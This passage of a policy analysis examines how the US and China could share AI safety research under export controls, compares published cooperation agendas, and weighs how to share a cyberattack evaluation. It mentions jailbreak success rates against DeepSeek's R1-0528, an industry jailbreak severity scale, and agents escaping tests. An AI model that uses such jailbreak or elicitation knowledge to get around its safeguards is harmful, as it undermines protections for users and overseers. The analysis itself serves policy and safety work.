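Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, noted that the government still hadn't published the framework. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing could disrupt safety work between allies, since Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release. It would make a joint test with China even harder.

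Conner's think tank often criticizes the Trump administration, and two cases in one month don't prove that a settled licensing system exists. Still, those cases give any company with a powerful new model a strong reason to ask for permission. The framework is much less relevant to Chinese developers because it excludes open models and relies on voluntary cooperation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) contrasts that cooperation with the problem of laboratories in adversarial nations.

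### China's rules

China's own Export Control Law of 2020 covers dual-use technology and related technical data. A separate government catalogue lists technologies that need an export licence, and in 2020 the government added some AI techniques to it, including ways of recommending content to individual users. China's data rules also require a government security assessment before a company sends "important data" abroad.

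A Chinese laboratory might therefore be free to send Americans its test software but need permission to send the results. If the results showed how a model had broken into Chinese power companies, officials could well treat them as important data.

China may also restrict access to its models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed and limiting access to approved users. That would prevent some misuse, but American testers could no longer download those models to examine them.

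### Do the rules recognise safety research?

American export rules hardly distinguish safety research from other AI research. The exemptions for published work, fundamental research and standards don't depend on whether the work would make AI safer. Just Security explains that control depends on what the information contains, regardless of whether a person or an AI system produced it. For example, controlled details of a missile guidance system would still be controlled if they appeared in the answer key to a safety test.

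Recent policy has done little to change this. The June executive order deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a shift away from safety concerns such as aligning AI with human values.

The exemption for standards happens to help some safety work. For example, American and Chinese engineers could use it to agree on a format for incident reports. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols a relatively safe area for cooperation because the protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. But they warn that governments and companies use standards to promote their own interests.

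A general exemption for "safety research" would be easy to abuse, because developers could give that label to work that mainly makes models more capable. Exempting specific things, such as incident reports and warnings about failed training methods, would be safer.

The government can also keep controls on some material after it is published. For example, it still controls files for making guns on computer-controlled machines, even after someone posts them online. A similar rule could cover test tasks that contain working cyberattacks without restricting other safety research. A broad ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend in court, because the US Constitution protects publication as speech.

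### One test, shared four ways

The hacking test from the beginning shows how much the form of sharing matters. Suppose the test gives a model several days to break into a copy of a water company's network, and the test's tasks include working attacks on real software.

If the test were published openly, every Chinese developer could use it, experts anywhere could look for mistakes in it, and no Chinese official would have to trust a private American briefing. But criminals could read it too. Chinese intelligence agencies probably already employ people who can write such attacks, so they would learn little, while a small gang might learn a great deal. The tasks could therefore be fairly safe to show to the Chinese government but too dangerous to publish.

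In a closed exchange, the laboratory would give the tasks only to a Chinese government institute. This would keep the tasks from the gang at first, but it would give China an advantage over every country that hadn't seen them. American officials would have to trust the institute not to pass the attacks to the Chinese army or use them against a third country.

Secrets also become harder to keep as more people learn them. If each person who knows the tasks has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is:

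- with 10 people: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%
- with 100 people: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

An exchange between two small teams might stay private for years, but one that involved whole companies probably wouldn't.

The law can make this narrow exchange harder than publication, because a test shared privately doesn't qualify for the exemption for published work. This conflicts with the 2023 advice to consider showing risky findings only to people who work on safeguards. But the government can permit an exchange. In June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic, quoted by Reddie, let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. A similar letter could authorise one Chinese institute to receive one test.

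If American and Chinese engineers built the test together, both sides would understand it better and have more reason to trust its results. Each side would also see how the other's laboratory ran its models and protected its computers. In the United States, the rules on deemed exports would apply to their meetings. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that those rules can apply even when foreign employees or contractors use a controlled model indirectly, through other company software.

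The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. The laboratory could therefore let a Chinese engineer in California run a compiled copy of the test without a deemed-export licence. But the engineer wouldn't learn how the test worked, so much of the benefit of working together would disappear.

The laboratory could also share only a summary, as Sheehan advises when the technical detail is too risky. It could tell Chinese developers that hour-long tests had missed a dangerous ability, and that tests should give models several days and ordinary hacking tools. This general warning probably wouldn't count as controlled technology. It would reveal a little about elicitation, but a criminal couldn't use it to carry out an attack.

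The summary could include a rating of how serious the danger was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for jailbreaks that scores four things:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

A similar scale for test results would show Chinese officials how urgent a warning was without telling anyone how to repeat the attack. But the officials couldn't check the rating themselves, and Chinese engineers might still build a poor test from the summary.

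For this test, the summary looks like the best way to start. The laboratory could publish it with the software that runs the test, and privately send the attacks to the companies whose products they exploit. Once most water companies had installed the patches, the laboratory could consider publishing the tasks as well.

### When to share, and what to ask for

The laboratory should send its summary before a Chinese developer releases a model with the dangerous ability. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos because they ran on servers it controlled, but Moonshot could not switch off copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

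Officials can't undo the release of a test either, because Chinese engineers will keep what they have learned even if the exchange ends. That can be a reason to wait, but if the review takes nine months, the dangerous model may already be on thousands of computers. Starting with a summary reduces both risks, because the developer gets it quickly and the laboratory can still decide later whether to reveal more.

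Sharing in stages also makes it easier to ask for something in return. The United States could offer one part of a test, wait for a Chinese method of similar value, and then offer the next part. If China sent nothing, the United States would have given away only one part. This makes sense for methods with some competitive value, but less sense for a warning that would prevent an accident affecting Americans, because withholding it would delay their own protection.

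Sheehan opposes any bargain in which China offers to do more on safety if the United States loosens its export controls on chips. Sheehan argues that half-hearted concessions wouldn't make AI safer, and that the Americans should walk away if such a bargain is all Chinese officials want. Chinese officials may find it hard to separate safety from export controls, since their own safety framework lists the controls as a risk.

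The first meetings could avoid bargaining and, as MacCarthy suggests, start with information about risks and ways to assess them, without expecting an agreement. The Americans might learn something even if China shared no research. Sheehan thinks such talks often show whether the other side has seriously considered a risk. If Chinese engineers responded to the summary by asking which tools the model had and how often it failed, that would probably mean they were working on a test of their own.

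## What do published lists recommend, and do they agree?

Officials preparing for such a meeting can draw on several lists that researchers have already published of what the two countries could discuss, exchange or build together. Bucknall and colleagues wrote the most systematic one. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) and its 2026 edition are mainly lists of research priorities, but they mark some items as "areas of mutual interest" for competing companies and countries.

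Most of the others are short commentaries. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), published in Foreign Affairs in April, proposes cooperation on testing and on some safeguards. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) builds on that article and on Sheehan's proposal. Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for security studies in China, has suggested where a renewed dialogue could begin.

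| List | Method | What to share or discuss | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' dialogue in Venice, 2024 | Joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists | Emergency preparedness, research on safety and verification | The risks are global |
| RAND | Commentary | Risk-management frameworks, danger thresholds, incident reporting | Technical safety methods often help build stronger AI |
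| Bucknall and colleagues | Judged four areas against four risks | Verification and protocols; infrastructure and evaluation are harder | Verification and protocols deal mostly with what both sides already know |
| *Singapore Consensus* | Draft by eight experts, revised after comments from conference participants | Danger thresholds, some tests for dangerous abilities, incident records, reviews of risk management | Developers would benefit from sharing |
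| Singapore, 2026 edition | Update of the 2025 text, revised in the same way | Thresholds, tests and incident reporting again, plus training-data filters, open-weight safety, verification hardware and standards for AI agents | Developers would risk little by collaborating |
| Knight and Singer | Essay | How to organise tests, safeguards outside the model | The way testers look for risks gives away less than what they find |
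| MacCarthy and Schonander | Commentary | Testing, alignment, control, open-model security | Experts can exchange methods without bargaining |
| Sheehan | Commentary | Approaches to testing, emerging threats, experience of regulation | Each country needs safe AI for its own security |
| Tsinghua CISS | Proposal based on the International AI Safety Report's risk categories | Preventing cyber and biological misuse by non-state groups | This is the clearest opportunity for early cooperation |

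The earlier Singapore report marks four areas where developers would gain by sharing. The 2026 edition marks seven, using a looser definition that covers areas where developers could work together at little risk. The new definition may not explain the increase. For example, the 2026 edition marks standards for AI agents because they work only if the whole industry adopts them, which would have met the older definition too. Neither edition claims to mark every suitable area.

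### Where the lists agree

American and Chinese authors agree most clearly about which harms to start with. MacCarthy and Schonander's short list of risks begins with hacking and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, much like the Tsinghua proposal. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by members of both delegations to an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019, discusses how the two countries might coordinate against such misuse. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent also said official talks were meant to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

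Incident reporting has the widest support among the activities. RAND, Bucknall and colleagues, and both Singapore editions recommend it. *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) also recommends it, along with joint research and red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Their proposals on AI incidents differ, however. RAND suggests that American officials learn how China runs its reporting schemes, while the Singapore contributors want companies and countries to pool records of serious incidents, as aircraft makers do. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular meetings modelled partly on the two countries' existing military talks about safety at sea.

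Bucknall and colleagues would begin with a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules about what to report and to whom. That order seems right, because without a shared definition a Chinese official might report a chatbot's political remarks while an American official reported only agents that had escaped from a test.

Even a technical standard can be misused to gain an advantage in trade. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards so that they can't favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues write that China has used this requirement to justify imposing telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations had largely pushed through on foreign companies in China, though they consider such abuse the exception.

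### Which part of an evaluation?

The lists appear to disagree most about evaluation, but they are often discussing different layers of it. Knight and Singer put evaluation at the centre of their proposal, Bucknall and colleagues rank it among the harder areas for cooperation, and RAND warns that developers can train a model on a test.

Knight and Singer mainly want to share experimental design. American and Chinese experts could discuss how to organise red teams, how to use AI models as attackers, and which harmless laboratory experiments can stand in for dangerous ones. The experts would keep their specific tactics, their elicitation methods and any dangerous biological knowledge to themselves. Bucknall and colleagues worry about much the same secrets, but see little risk in sharing basic research on how to measure AI systems.

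The lists disagree more about sharing findings. Knight and Singer want the two countries to focus on how to look for risks "rather than the specifics of what they find". The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a country that discovers a new system could help criminals around the world and tells others so they can reduce the danger. A warning without details would probably satisfy both. Knight and Singer's rule would be too strict if officials took it to forbid even such a warning.

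The 2025 Singapore text also cautioned that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition omits this warning, so an official who read only that edition could miss one of the main dangers.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest avoiding sensitive subjects by testing, for example, whether models produce false or biased content. Such tests would reveal little about weapons or computer networks. But a joint US-Chinese test of bias could quickly turn into an argument about Taiwan. Testing for errors in medicine or computer code would be a better place to start.

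### Thresholds and promises

RAND and the Singapore contributors recommend discussing thresholds, often called red lines, at which a model becomes too dangerous or needs extra precautions. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone discussing red lines until the talks have built some trust. They also reject the analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion that the two governments could soon agree on red lines for matters such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft.

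The disagreement is partly about what a red line does. Two scientists could agree that a model is high-risk if it raises beginners' success at a set of laboratory tasks from 5% to 20%. A promise by both governments never to release such a model would be a much bigger step, and might take years longer to agree on. MacCarthy and Schonander think this kind of commitment is premature.

They would still have to word the threshold carefully. Knight and Singer would keep secret the precise biological or chemical knowledge that makes a model unsafe. A threshold could give a success rate on harmless tasks without revealing that knowledge, but a list of the exact steps a model must not explain could guide a terrorist.

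### Alignment, interpretability and open models

Bucknall and colleagues left alignment and interpretability out of their four areas without rejecting either. They chose areas where cooperation was already emerging or had prominent supporters, and they invited others to assess more. An official therefore can't use their ranking to judge whether an interpretability tool is safer to share than an evaluation.

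Knight and Singer would treat as "off-limits" any approach that requires access to a model's inner workings, because it could reveal proprietary methods that strengthen a rival. That would exclude most interpretability research and probably much alignment training. They would prefer that states discuss safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and limits on what an agent may do. MacCarthy and Schonander follow them on many points but include alignment among the topics for exchange.

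Open-weight models are a problem for Knight and Singer's rule. Knight and Singer cite American government research which found that R1-0528, one of DeepSeek's open models, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did. Standard jailbreaks got harmful answers from R1-0528 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American systems.

A filter outside the model does not stop a criminal who downloads the weights. Almost all Chinese models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, so the safeguards that Knight and Singer would share are least effective against the people who most want to misuse those models.

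Once a model has been downloaded, only the protections built into the model itself are sure to remain. The 2026 Singapore edition cites an experiment in which researchers removed texts about biological hazards from a model's training data. This made the model more than ten times as resistant to later training in the subject as methods applied after the initial training did. The contributors marked shared filters for such data as an area of mutual interest, since no developer benefits from instructions for biological weapons in its training data.

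Knight and Singer's reason for secrecy is also weaker for open models. Anyone can examine their inner workings, so an American researcher can help repair one without revealing how an American company built its own. The rule makes more sense for closed models and unpublished training methods.

### A joint agenda or parallel work?

The Venice statement, Bucknall and colleagues' study and the Singapore reports all include verification, but RAND, Knight and Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander, and Sheehan leave it out of the topics they recommend. The difference depends more on whether the authors expect an agreement that would need verifying than on the risks of verification research.

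Sheehan calls the alternative "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China would each decide how to make AI safer for their own security, whatever the other did. Exchanges would help both do this well and show each what the other was doing, so that leaders didn't assume the worst for lack of information. A binding agreement would be a bonus. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made within the two countries rather than between them.

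MacCarthy and Schonander give the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model. In their account, each president already thought humans should control the decision to use these weapons, and neither made this conditional on the other. The two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory could adopt an American test without a promise from Washington in return.

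Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, thinks the talks should go further and aim for agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities. Such limits would depend on verification.

Parallel work looks more achievable in late 2026 because it doesn't depend on trust or a treaty. But Sheehan concedes that it might not be enough, and that the countries would then have to adapt quickly. If they had put off verification research until then, they would be negotiating limits they couldn't check.

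### The same people on several lists

Later lists often draw on earlier ones, so agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Bucknall and colleagues included verification partly because the scientists in Venice had recommended it. Both Singapore editions cited Bucknall and colleagues when they named verification as an area of mutual interest. Yoshua Bengio also took part in all four.

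Other names recur too. Scott Singer co-wrote both the Bucknall paper and the Foreign Affairs article, and Sören Mindermann worked on the Bucknall paper and helped write both Singapore reports. An official shouldn't count each repetition of an idea as a separate opinion, though experts may return to an idea because it is good.

None of these lists is based on measurements of how much an exchange would improve safety or help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues reasoned from examples, and the Singapore organisers collected comments. Kimmel collected ratings, but only from a small group.

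Chinese experts had more say in some lists than in others. The Bucknall paper has 22 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese affiliation, so its judgement of what rivals can safely share comes from one side. Two of the eight experts who planned the 2025 Singapore report worked at Chinese institutions, as did five of the 14 on the 2026 steering committee. One of them, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, also advises the Chinese government.

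The 2026 contributors included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the government-affiliated institute that tests models. No contributor is listed as working for its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. American officials may therefore feel little obligation to follow recommendations that Chinese officials helped discuss.

### From lists to actual sharing

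The Singapore process has itself produced some sharing. The 2026 edition came with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, for which leading developers described their own practices. The report sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and ensuring that people can interrupt it. This openly published report covers general practices, which are much easier to share than an unpublished technique.

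Government actions are harder to credit to the lists. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles what many authors had asked for, but the official results didn't mention research. MacCarthy and Schonander had also urged the two governments to restart talks before the May summit. But they say the turning point was Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had found unknown software flaws and that the company wouldn't release the model publicly.

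Anthropic shared Mythos for defensive work through Project Glasswing, which grew to include 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese defenders, but they would keep the subject off the agenda because American politics makes such access impossible.

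Even a modest agenda needs people who can discuss it. The United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while China sent mainly political and foreign-policy officials. Knight and Singer suggest bringing in researchers close to the Chinese government, such as those at Shanghai AI Lab, and using Britain's AI Security Institute as a go-between. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because of rumours that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior politicians, to the next round.
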